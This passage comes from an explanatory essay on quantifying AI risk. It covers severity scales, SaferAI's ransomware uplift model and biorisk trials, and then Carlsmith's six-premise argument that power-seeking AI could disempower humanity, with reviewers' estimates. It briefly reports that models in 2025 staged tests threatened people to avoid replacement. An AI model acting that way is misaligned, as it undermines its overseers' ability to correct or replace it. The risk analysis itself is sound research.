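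The figures differ by a factor of 200,000, but most of them come from either/or thresholds rather than from anyone's view of what a life is worth. A legislator who writes "50 deaths or $1 billion" means that either is serious enough for the law to apply, and the two needn't be equally bad. LEAP's forecasters likewise only had to estimate the probability that at least one of the two limits would be passed.

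The MIT scale began in the same way, but its mean severity treats all harms at the same level as equal. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as 5 in the average, which implies an exchange rate of $100,000 per death. That rate was partly an accident. The researchers first set the threshold for catastrophic losses at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death. They raised it tenfold after learning in pilot tests that some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage each year. This left a gap in the scale, and one expert asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

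Governments price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to make their own lives slightly safer. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a risk of one in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation has used a figure of about $13 million in recent years. At that rate, a loss of $100 billion weighs as much as about 7,700 deaths, and a million deaths weigh as much as $13 trillion. The MIT scale gives a death less than a hundredth of the weight that the $13 million figure does, and the LEAP threshold, if read as an equivalence, would give it about 150 times as much. The official figure isn't the correct answer for AI catastrophes either, because it describes how people trade money against tiny risks to themselves. A disaster that kills a million people may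 be worse than a million separate accidents, because it also destroys families, hospitals and governments.

Harms that can't be counted are even harder to place. On the MIT scale, an authoritarian takeover is at the same level as a loss of $100 million. Authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can remove) is at the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues themselves suggest it might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

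### How experts read the scale

Experts' comments on their ratings suggest that many were thinking of financial losses. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be $100 billion and so "catastrophic", even if AI was making the world richer overall. Another wrote that cyberattacks already cost more each year than the catastrophic threshold.

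If everyone had read the scale as that second expert did, the average estimate for the probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%, but it was 21%. Other experts must have excluded attacks that would have happened without AI, looked for one enormous event instead of adding up five years of smaller ones, or thought mainly of deaths. The average therefore combines answers to several different questions.

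An expert on unequal performance raised another difficulty with a medical example. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The scale has no rule for whether an assessor should count all of those deaths or only the deaths beyond what the likely alternative would cause. If the alternative is a blood test that the same patients' insurance won't pay for, the formula may do little extra harm. The scale also has no rule for weighing gains against losses.

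This affects how worried readers should be. Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable", and they cite US guidelines on dam safety. In the MIT Sloan press release, the study's senior author makes the comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Such rules are mainly about deaths. A 10% chance of a million deaths would be far outside them, but they are a poor guide to a 10% chance that AI-related fraud and hacking cost the world $100 billion over five years, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in one year. The study can't show how much of each 10% refers to deaths and how much to financial losses.

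### Why the LEAP figures are lower

LEAP's median expert estimated a 0.08% to 1% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, depending on the pace of progress. The highest figure in the MIT study for the same year is 21.5%, roughly 21 to 270 times as high. The two sources use different thresholds, statistics and panels, and published results allow a rough estimate of how much each difference matters.

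Most of the gap comes from the threshold. LEAP's own experts gave the lesser event a roughly 15% chance of happening by 2031, and the MIT figure is only about 1.4 times that.

The MIT study reports means and LEAP reports medians, and that difference alone would explain the gap between their figures. In the two latest AI Impacts surveys of researchers, the mean was 1.8 times the median in one and 3.2 times in the other. If the MIT answers are similarly skewed, their median for dangerous capabilities would be between 7% and 12%, below LEAP's 15%.

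That leaves little for differences between the panels to explain, but it doesn't prove that the panels agree, because the two questions also differ in ways that should have opposite effects on the figures. The MIT figure is for one risk out of 24, whereas LEAP's covers any event driven by AI and requires only 50 deaths. Both differences should make the MIT figure lower. But the MIT scale also counts lost rights and ruined institutions, and experts could add up small losses over five years, which should make it higher. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. For the lesser event in LEAP, superforecasters gave the higher probability. A proper test would put the same question to both panels and publish the mean and median for each.

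### Permanence, distribution and future people

An assessor building a severity scale has to decide how to treat lasting harm. The MIT scale mentions reversibility in its column on the environment and lock-in in its column on democracy, but makes no such distinction for deaths or money. One option is to multiply the harm by how long it lasts. If ten million people lose their political rights for two years, that is 20 million person-years of lost rights, and if the regime lasts for 50 years, it is 500 million. A scale that records only whether a takeover happened would rate the two the same. Even after multiplying by duration, the assessor still has to decide whether losing the chance to put things right makes a permanent loss worse than a very long one.

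The scale must also deal with who suffers. One expert in the MIT study rated power centralization partly by the money that investors would lose if big companies drove promising AI start-ups out of business, and placed those losses in the "severe" band. On a plain dollar scale they weigh as much as the same sum stolen from pensioners. Economists sometimes correct for this with a weight,

w = (average income / person's income)^η

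where η expresses how much more a dollar matters to the poor. If η is 1, a dollar lost by someone on $10,000 a year counts ten times as much as a dollar lost by someone on $100,000. If η is 0, both count the same. The value of a statistical life raises a similar problem, because poorer people can pay less for safety. Anyone who applies each country's own figure will give a death in Malawi less weight than a death in Norway.

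Counting future people changes severity comparisons the most. The MIT scale puts both "Over 1 million deaths" and "existential threat to humanity" at level 5, so it does not distinguish a terrible epidemic from human extinction. On that scale, a risk with a 20% chance of killing a million people has a catastrophic probability 200 times as high as a risk with a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion. But in expected deaths among people alive today, the second risk is 40 times as bad, with 8 million against 200,000. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born will think it worse still. How much worse depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted and on whether preventing a life is a harm at all. A discount rate can shrink that additional harm to almost nothing. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as a death today. Economists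 discount money because it can earn interest, but many philosophers see no reason to value a life less because it comes later.

Any list of harms also leaves out some victims, and none of the ten areas covers animals or AI systems. To rate the risk called "AI welfare", experts had to adapt the column on human rights. Many found this so hard that the researchers left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that the risk is minor.

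### Making the values visible

Keeping the harms separate avoids most of these problems. An assessor can report expected deaths, financial losses and the chance of a lasting loss of rights in three columns. If one risk is worse than another in every column, it ranks higher however readers weigh the harms. But the assessor has to ask experts about each harm separately. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart, lets readers sort the 24 risks by the chance of catastrophe, the chance of another severity level, or mean severity. It cannot show how much of a catastrophic rating was about deaths, because each expert combined ten areas of harm into one answer.

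A funder with one budget needs weights to compare risks that rank differently in separate columns. She should publish those weights and the point at which the order changes. In the opening example, with 100 deaths against $5 billion, she could write that "the deadly risk comes first if a death weighs more than $50 million." This is more useful than a score because a reader who disagrees about the weight can see whether it matters. She should do the same for the weights on the steps between levels, since they determine whether misalignment ranks above false information.

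Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors, the examples that define each severity level in each area. This would remove the crudest mismatches, such as rating a takeover as equal to a $100 million loss. Specialists can estimate how many people a failed power grid would kill or how long a surveillance state tends to last. But they have no special standing to decide how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy, so a panel on that question should include members of the public, among them people from the countries and income groups that would bear the harm. If the panel can't agree, its range of weights is still worth publishing so that assessors can check whether a ranking holds across that range.

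## Estimating malicious-use risk

Malicious use is the easiest of the three kinds of risk to model because criminals have already carried out many attacks, investigators know roughly who the attackers are, and most attacks consist of steps that must all succeed. Security specialists were quantifying the risk of such attacks before they worried about AI. Jackson and colleagues regard a framework called Factor Analysis of Information Risk as the most mature of these efforts. Its users estimate how often attackers strike, how likely they are to succeed and how much each loss costs. But its designers had human attackers in mind, whose abilities change slowly, and it offers no way to trace what a new AI capability makes possible.

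For one type of attack over one year, the estimate is a product of four factors:

expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

AI could change any of these four factors. It might let less skilled people try an attack, let each attacker try more often, make each attempt more likely to work, or help attackers go after richer victims. Assessors use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases an attacker's reach, success or damage. Because the factors multiply, a modest 20% rise in all four roughly doubles the expected harm.

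### Building a baseline for ransomware

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed this formula into a full procedure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps: choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the harm without AI, find test results that indicate what AI can do, estimate the uplift, and combine everything. They don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as job losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine types of cyberattack.

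Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI's initial lists allow 560 combinations. Its researchers dropped those that were unrealistic, historically rare, near-duplicates of others or unlikely to change with AI, which left nine. In one of these, gangs of about ten people with about $1 million to spend steal data from firms with 75 to 250 employees, lock the firms' files and demand a ransom. Human experts estimated the uplift for this scenario only.

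Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm such gangs would do without AI:

- Actors. They started from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that about 200 of these are gangs of ten. They then kept only the share that attacks firms of this size, both steals and locks data, and breaks in by the route the scenario covers. That left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.
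- Attempts. A gang's working hours would allow about 150 attempts a year, records of past attacks suggested 350, and the income needed to keep a gang together suggested 400. They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.
- Chance of success. Nine steps can fail, and each has a probability of success between 50% and 90%. Multiplying the nine gives 6.4%.
- Harm. Recovery costs a firm about $650,000. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so ransom adds about $165,000 per successful attack. The total is roughly $0.8 million.

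The baseline is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The calculation is less exact than it looks. Failed attacks leave few public records, so the number of attempts and the chance of success are both partly guesses. Successful attacks are easier to count. One large ransomware operation had about 190 affiliates and more than 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year, and other records suggest up to six. Murray and colleagues took the figure to be three or four per person, which makes 30 to 40 a year for a gang of ten. Yet their own numbers for attempts and chance of success imply only about 13 (200 × 6.4%). If an "affiliate" in those records is usually a whole gang, the figure should be three to six per gang. With ten gangs and $0.8 million per success, the yearly harm is $240–320 million if an affiliate is one person and $24–48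 million if it is a gang. The definition of "affiliate" can therefore change the baseline about tenfold, even before any effect of AI is included.

Murray and colleagues checked the result against an outside total. In the model, these gangs collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. Their members make up roughly a thirtieth of all affiliates, so if every affiliate earned the same, total ransoms would be about $600 million. An industry estimate for 2024 was $813 million. This makes the ransom part of the model plausible, but ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled harm.

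### From test scores to dollars

To estimate uplift, the researchers measured AI capability using two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each factor, experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated what the factor's value would be if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve and attackers had full access to the system.

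Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to play the part of several experts. They also had it estimate the ransomware scenario so they could compare its estimates with the human experts'.

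The last step turns each answer into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the researchers used one whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If the number of gangs lay between 1 and 40 and was most likely 10, the mean would be 13.5. It exceeds 10 because there is more room for error above the best guess than below it. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. Repeating this many times (100,000 in the results below) is called a Monte Carlo simulation, and it produces a range of totals instead of a single one.

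The published uplift figures for the ransomware scenario come from the simulated experts. The last row of the table is the product of the most likely values, as in the baseline, and includes ransoms only for victims who pay.

| Most likely value | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
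| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

With the AI of October 2025, the chance of success rises by about 70% and the other factors each rise by 8% to 20%. Together, these moderate increases multiply the harm by about 2.5.

These products only illustrate how the model works, because multiplying most likely values ignores the uncertainty around them. The simulation, which includes that uncertainty, gives a most likely total of $103 million for the AI of October 2025, with a 5% chance that the total is below $9 million and a 5% chance that it is above $1.7 billion. The similarity between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI makes no difference, because the baseline is a plain product while the $103 million is the peak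 of a very lopsided distribution, far below its mean. Murray and colleagues compare means instead, and find an increase in seven of the nine scenarios. They attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Such ranges leave out high values, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

Murray and colleagues also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI, because determined users could still get around the safeguards of leading models. If safeguards stopped 80% of attackers from using it, the extra $160 million or so in the middle column would shrink to about $32 million. The estimates also leave out any new defences, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

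### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans expected a far larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

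Part of the reason is that success rates cannot exceed 100%, whereas the number of gangs and the damage they do have no such ceiling. A step that succeeds 60% of the time can improve by a factor of 1.7 at most, and even if AI made all nine steps certain to succeed, the overall chance of success could rise only about sixteenfold.

Test scores measure only what AI can do, so they are a poor guide to how many people would attempt extortion. Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. An assessor with limited time should therefore prioritize evidence about who would attack and how much a successful attack would cost its victims, such as court records, insurance claims and interviews with investigators.

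The probabilities still matter. In the simulation for the AI of October 2025, the chance of success ranges from 0.4% to 15%, a factor of about 34, while the number of gangs ranges from 4 to 58, a factor of about 16. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, so moderate uncertainty about each step makes the product very uncertain. Across the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total.

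### Epidemics, where there is little history

There have been too few biological attacks to build a baseline from, so the historical record gives little more than an upper limit on the risk. If the yearly risk were a constant 6%, the chance of fifty years without such an attack would be only about 5%. The chance would be 47% at a yearly risk of 1.5%, and 86% at 0.3%. Fifty years without an attack would therefore make 6% look too high, but would hardly help anyone choose between 1.5% and 0.3%.

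Those two figures come from experts in a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the baseline at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the estimate fell back to 0.4%. If each yearly risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3%, 14% and 4%, respectively.

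Most of the specialists had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model released in 2025 had already reached it by the time the study came out. The 1.5% estimate may not apply today, however, because a specialist who imagined AI passing the test in 2032 may also have imagined a world in which AI is better at many other things and more people know how to use it.

A written test also can't show whether AI helps a beginner at the laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025 and published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, a difference of roughly one person. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI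 made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The interval includes the possibility that AI made novices less successful. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, where doubling and halving are equal steps, there is about an 85% probability that AI helped at all and about a 13% probability that it at least doubled their success.

To see what this does to a risk estimate, suppose that 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% baseline come from novices, and that everything depends on whether they succeed at one such task. That split is invented. The yearly risk is then

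0.2% + 0.1% × uplift

which gives 0.27% at the bottom of the interval, 0.34% at the central estimate and 0.46% at the top. If the novices have to succeed at three such tasks in a row, and AI has the same effect on each, the uplift has to be cubed:

| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift on one task | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.62 |
| Uplift on three tasks | 0.41 | 2.7 | 18 |
| Yearly risk, one task | 0.27% | 0.34% | 0.46% |
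| Yearly risk, three tasks | 0.24% | 0.47% | 2.0% |

The high end in the second case is possible only if fewer than one novice in 18 would succeed without AI. Even so, the same trial result is consistent with AI slightly lowering the yearly risk and with AI raising it almost sevenfold, and reporting only the central estimate of 1.4 would hide that range.

The trial doesn't contradict the specialists' fivefold increase, because it measured the chance of success per attempt, with models from mid-2025, while the specialists also had to consider how many more people might try. Estimating the overall risk requires combining the two. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues cite work in which Righetti considers how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if a hypothetical trial found that AI enabled ten more science undergraduates in every hundred to make a pathogen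 as complex as influenza. The answer depends heavily on how many people with such training would want to cause an epidemic, which no laboratory trial can measure.

### Asking for the total directly

An assessor could describe an AI system to experts and ask how much damage it will do in a year, instead of asking them for dozens of separate estimates. A good argument for this is that experts who think about the total can allow for reactions that the formula leaves out.

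Suppose AI doubles the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. Under the formula, the harm also doubles. But higher profits might attract 50% more gangs, which would raise the harm to three times its original level. Firms that keep losing money might then improve their defences and cut the chance of success by a third, which would bring the harm back down to twice its original level. The easiest victims may also run out, governments may step in, and defenders may use the same AI to find their own weak points first. Any of these changes could matter more than an accurate figure for one step of an attack.

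Agreement on the individual steps can also be misleading. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how to combine the steps. The modellers chose how to combine them, so the published result doesn't show the disagreement.

The modellers reply that narrow questions are easier to think about and agree on. Two experts asked to estimate total damage may have different attackers and victims in mind without anyone noticing. Itemised estimates also show where the risk comes from. If most of the uplift comes from one step, defenders know what to strengthen, which they couldn't learn from a single total. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that splitting a question up improved people's judgements, though the studies weren't about AI.

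Murray and colleagues acknowledge that detailed modelling has drawbacks. Modellers must specify each route to harm, and they will miss some that an expert would have allowed for intuitively. Experts may also imagine a different mechanism for each small question, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen. The researchers recognise that more gangs might join in as success becomes more likely, but they left this out to keep the calculation manageable. Including it would require even more estimates from the experts.

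The objection seems stronger on the size of the risk, because the reactions of attackers and defenders are too important to leave out, but the modellers have the better case on where to intervene. Asking the same experts to estimate both the individual items and the total takes little more effort than asking for the items alone. If an expert's items multiply to $260 million but she expects a total of $150 million, she can explain the difference. She may expect firms to make better backups, in which case the model needs another factor, or she may find that one of her answers was a mistake.

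### Benchmarks and baselines wear out

A benchmark is useful for this method only while AI systems still fail some of its tasks. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Once models solve every task, a better model gets the same score as its predecessor, and the estimated risk stops rising even if the real risk keeps rising. The right-hand column of the ransomware table gives the highest estimate these two benchmarks can produce. Switching to harder benchmarks requires consulting the experts again, and they need up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

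The baseline also becomes outdated. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on figures from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. Newer figures already include some of AI's effect, and nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred in the same year without it. An assessor who applies the full uplift to new figures counts part of that effect twice. If AI has already raised harm from $102 million to $153 million, multiplying the new figure by 2.5 gives about $380 million, while the model's estimate is about $260 million.

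Keeping the old figures avoids double counting but misses everything else that has changed. According to surveys by Sophos, a security company, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. A drop of that size could cancel most of the uplift in the middle column of the table.

An assessor can use crime in 2026 as the baseline, rather than crime in a world without AI, and estimate how much a more capable model would add. The baseline then includes any crime that AI already assisted that year, so this method doesn't estimate AI's whole contribution. But a developer deciding whether to release its next model mainly needs to know how much that model would add.

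## Estimating misalignment risk

The ransomware estimate could start from records of real gangs and losses. No such records exist for the worst outcome of misalignment, in which AI systems permanently take power away from people. Grey and Segerie observe that humanity could not learn from such a disaster and install better safeguards afterwards. The years without one are also weak evidence of safety, because for almost all of that time no AI system could have caused one.

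Developers can't estimate misalignment risk from the failure rates of a model's parts, as engineers do for reactors, because training adjusts billions of numbers to fit data and leaves no blueprint of what each part does. According to Touzet and colleagues, observing a model in the laboratory is also unlikely to determine how it will behave elsewhere.

The remaining evidence consists of analogies, step-by-step arguments, behaviour in tests, and incidents. One common analogy compares people to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds it suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas engineers can steer much of how an AI system develops. Comparisons with industrial accidents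 have a different weakness. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up, as a power-seeking AI system might.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also broke the standard argument into steps. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see how power would help them, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He splits the claim that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

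| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
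| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computers and freedom from interference will usually help an agent, whatever it ultimately wants. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, restates this in *Alignment report reviewer questions* as the claim that, for the vast majority of possible goals, the best course of action would include taking power that nobody meant to grant. A developer would then have to find one of the rare exceptions. Growiec and Prettner add that people can't specify their own values exactly, that training may produce goals other than the specified ones, and that nobody gets a second attempt once a system has taken over.

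Carlsmith still gave premise 3 a probability of only 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to remove every tendency to seek power, but a system is safe in practice if it behaves well in the situations it encounters, with limits on its abilities and people monitoring it. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many faults before deployment, unless a system was hiding them.

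His doubts about premise 4 rest partly on "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people in time. The $1 trillion threshold is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and he expected a good number of smaller accidents before anything that large.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles the product to 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the five gives 12%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high values gave a range of about 1% to 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

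### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published twelve of them with the reviewers' probabilities. The lowest overall figure was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest was more than 77%, from Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares's figure is almost four million times Thorstad's. The table compares ten of the twelve with Carlsmith. It leaves out Soares, whose total comes from a shorter version of the argument, and an anonymous computer scientist, who gave several answers only as upper or lower limits:

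| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Power lost | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
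| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the six premises multiply to about 44%, roughly two million times Thorstad's total. Premise 3 contributes a factor of 750 to that gap, premise 5 a factor of 190, premise 2 a factor of 4.5 and premise 4 a factor of 3. The two reviewers almost agree about premises 1 and 6. Less extreme reviewers disagree in a similar way. Eli Lifland's total is 74 times Garfinkel's, and premise 3 again contributes the most, a factor of 5.

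Two people can reach the same overall estimate for very different reasons, so an assessor can't predict from the total alone how each estimate would change if one premise became certain. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, while the engineer doubted that they would do $1 trillion of damage. If both became certain of premise 1 and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. The same change would raise Carlsmith's original estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%.

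Open Philanthropy also paid for 21 superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise. In May 2023 their combined figures were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, with an overall probability of 1%. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They apparently expected misaligned systems to be a real problem that people would contain.

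Some of the gap in these numbers comes from definitions and values. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's kind of system an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070, but in a separate question they gave human-level AI only a 40% chance by the same year. On premise 6, they gave a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95%. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave 50%, because he thought the systems' values might differ only subtly from human ones, or even be better. Testing would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on what makes a future good.

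### Whether multiplying steps lowers the answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and put his chances at 2%. A 50% chance at each stage would have given 1.6%. Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, uses Silver's forecast to argue that anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. Trump won the nomination, though a single surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong.

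The error has several sources. The main one, according to Yudkowsky as quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people forget to update as they go. To judge the sixth stage, Silver had to imagine a Trump who had already won the first five and was a stronger candidate than he had seemed in August. People who have learned to fear overconfidence also avoid high probabilities. The reference entry *multiple stage fallacy* notes that betting markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination in late March 2016. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention if he did. Without a market to point to, a forecaster who said 90% might have sounded reckless. The list of stages may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

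Soares applies this to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If an assessor tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, every answer drifts towards 50% and the product towards

1 / 2ⁿ

which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares tried both lengths himself and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He suspected that even his own figures were too low for this reason.

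A made-up case shows how much forgetting to update can matter. Imagine that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In a careless world, premises 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 60%, 90% and 70%, and in a careful one 20%, 40% and 10%. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, exactly Carlsmith's values, and their product is 10.4%. But the chance that all three are true is

½ × (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7) + ½ × (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 19.3%

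because if premise 3 turns out to be true, the world is probably a careless one, and premises 4 and 5 become more likely. Their correct values are then about 78% and 62%. With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, the overall estimate would be 9.5% instead of 5.1%.

Carlsmith knew of the problem and asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, though he accepted that people may estimate these badly. As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew the first result. He also conceded that his figure is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He would have added a percentage point or two for that.

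His main reply is that some events require several things to happen. Being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery is one example, and merging the steps would hide how unlikely it is. An AI catastrophe requires at least that someone builds the systems and that people then fail to control them.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing alternative routes to disaster can inflate its probability, just as listing required steps can shrink it. If any one of six independent dangers would cause disaster and each has a 50% chance of occurring, disaster is 98% likely. Soares suggests instead listing what humanity needs to survive, such as 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of getting all three is 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that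 people might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. If they had an even chance of surviving when at least one was missing, their overall chance of survival would be 61%.

Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact answer if the conditional probabilities are correct and no routes are missing. The bias comes from how people choose the numbers, so neither side can correct an estimate by a fixed amount. An assessor can at least look for the bias by also estimating the total directly. Kokotajlo, who shared the worry about multiple stages, gave an overall estimate of 65%, well above the 44% that his premises imply. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is also above the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their combined figures, though the product of medians need not equal the median of the totals.

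### Whether the premises are inflated

Thorstad objects from the opposite direction, arguing that Carlsmith conflates two claims. The first is that more power would help an agent reach its goals, which is nearly always true, even of toddlers. The second is that the agent will try to take power from humanity. A shopkeeper could do more with the money in the bank next door, but she doesn't rob it, because she might fail and be severely punished, and because she has other things to do.

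Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematical models in which most goals favour gaining power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to two such models. He concludes that the theorems do not establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the argument for catastrophe depends on.

Carlsmith has conceded that instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of his report. But he argues that people, too, often seek power when it is easy to get, and that this is dangerous even when ethics, laws and rivals restrain them. An AI system far more capable than its opponents might face weaker restraints.

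Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has proved premise 3, but a missing proof doesn't justify a probability of 0.1%. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that his reasoning is right and premise 3 deserves 0.1%, and allows a 5% chance that it is wrong and the premise deserves 40%. Her probability is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 2.1%

or about twenty times Thorstad's. A figure as low as his therefore requires almost complete confidence in the objection. There is also some evidence against such confidence. In the 2025 tests set in a fictional company, models made threats to avoid replacement, so at least in a staged situation they did more than stand to benefit from influence.

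Splitting the question into premises is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing an overall risk estimate. It shows that they disagree mostly about premises 3 and 5, and that evidence about how well people control AI systems would change more minds than another forecast of when those systems will arrive.

### How developers rate present models

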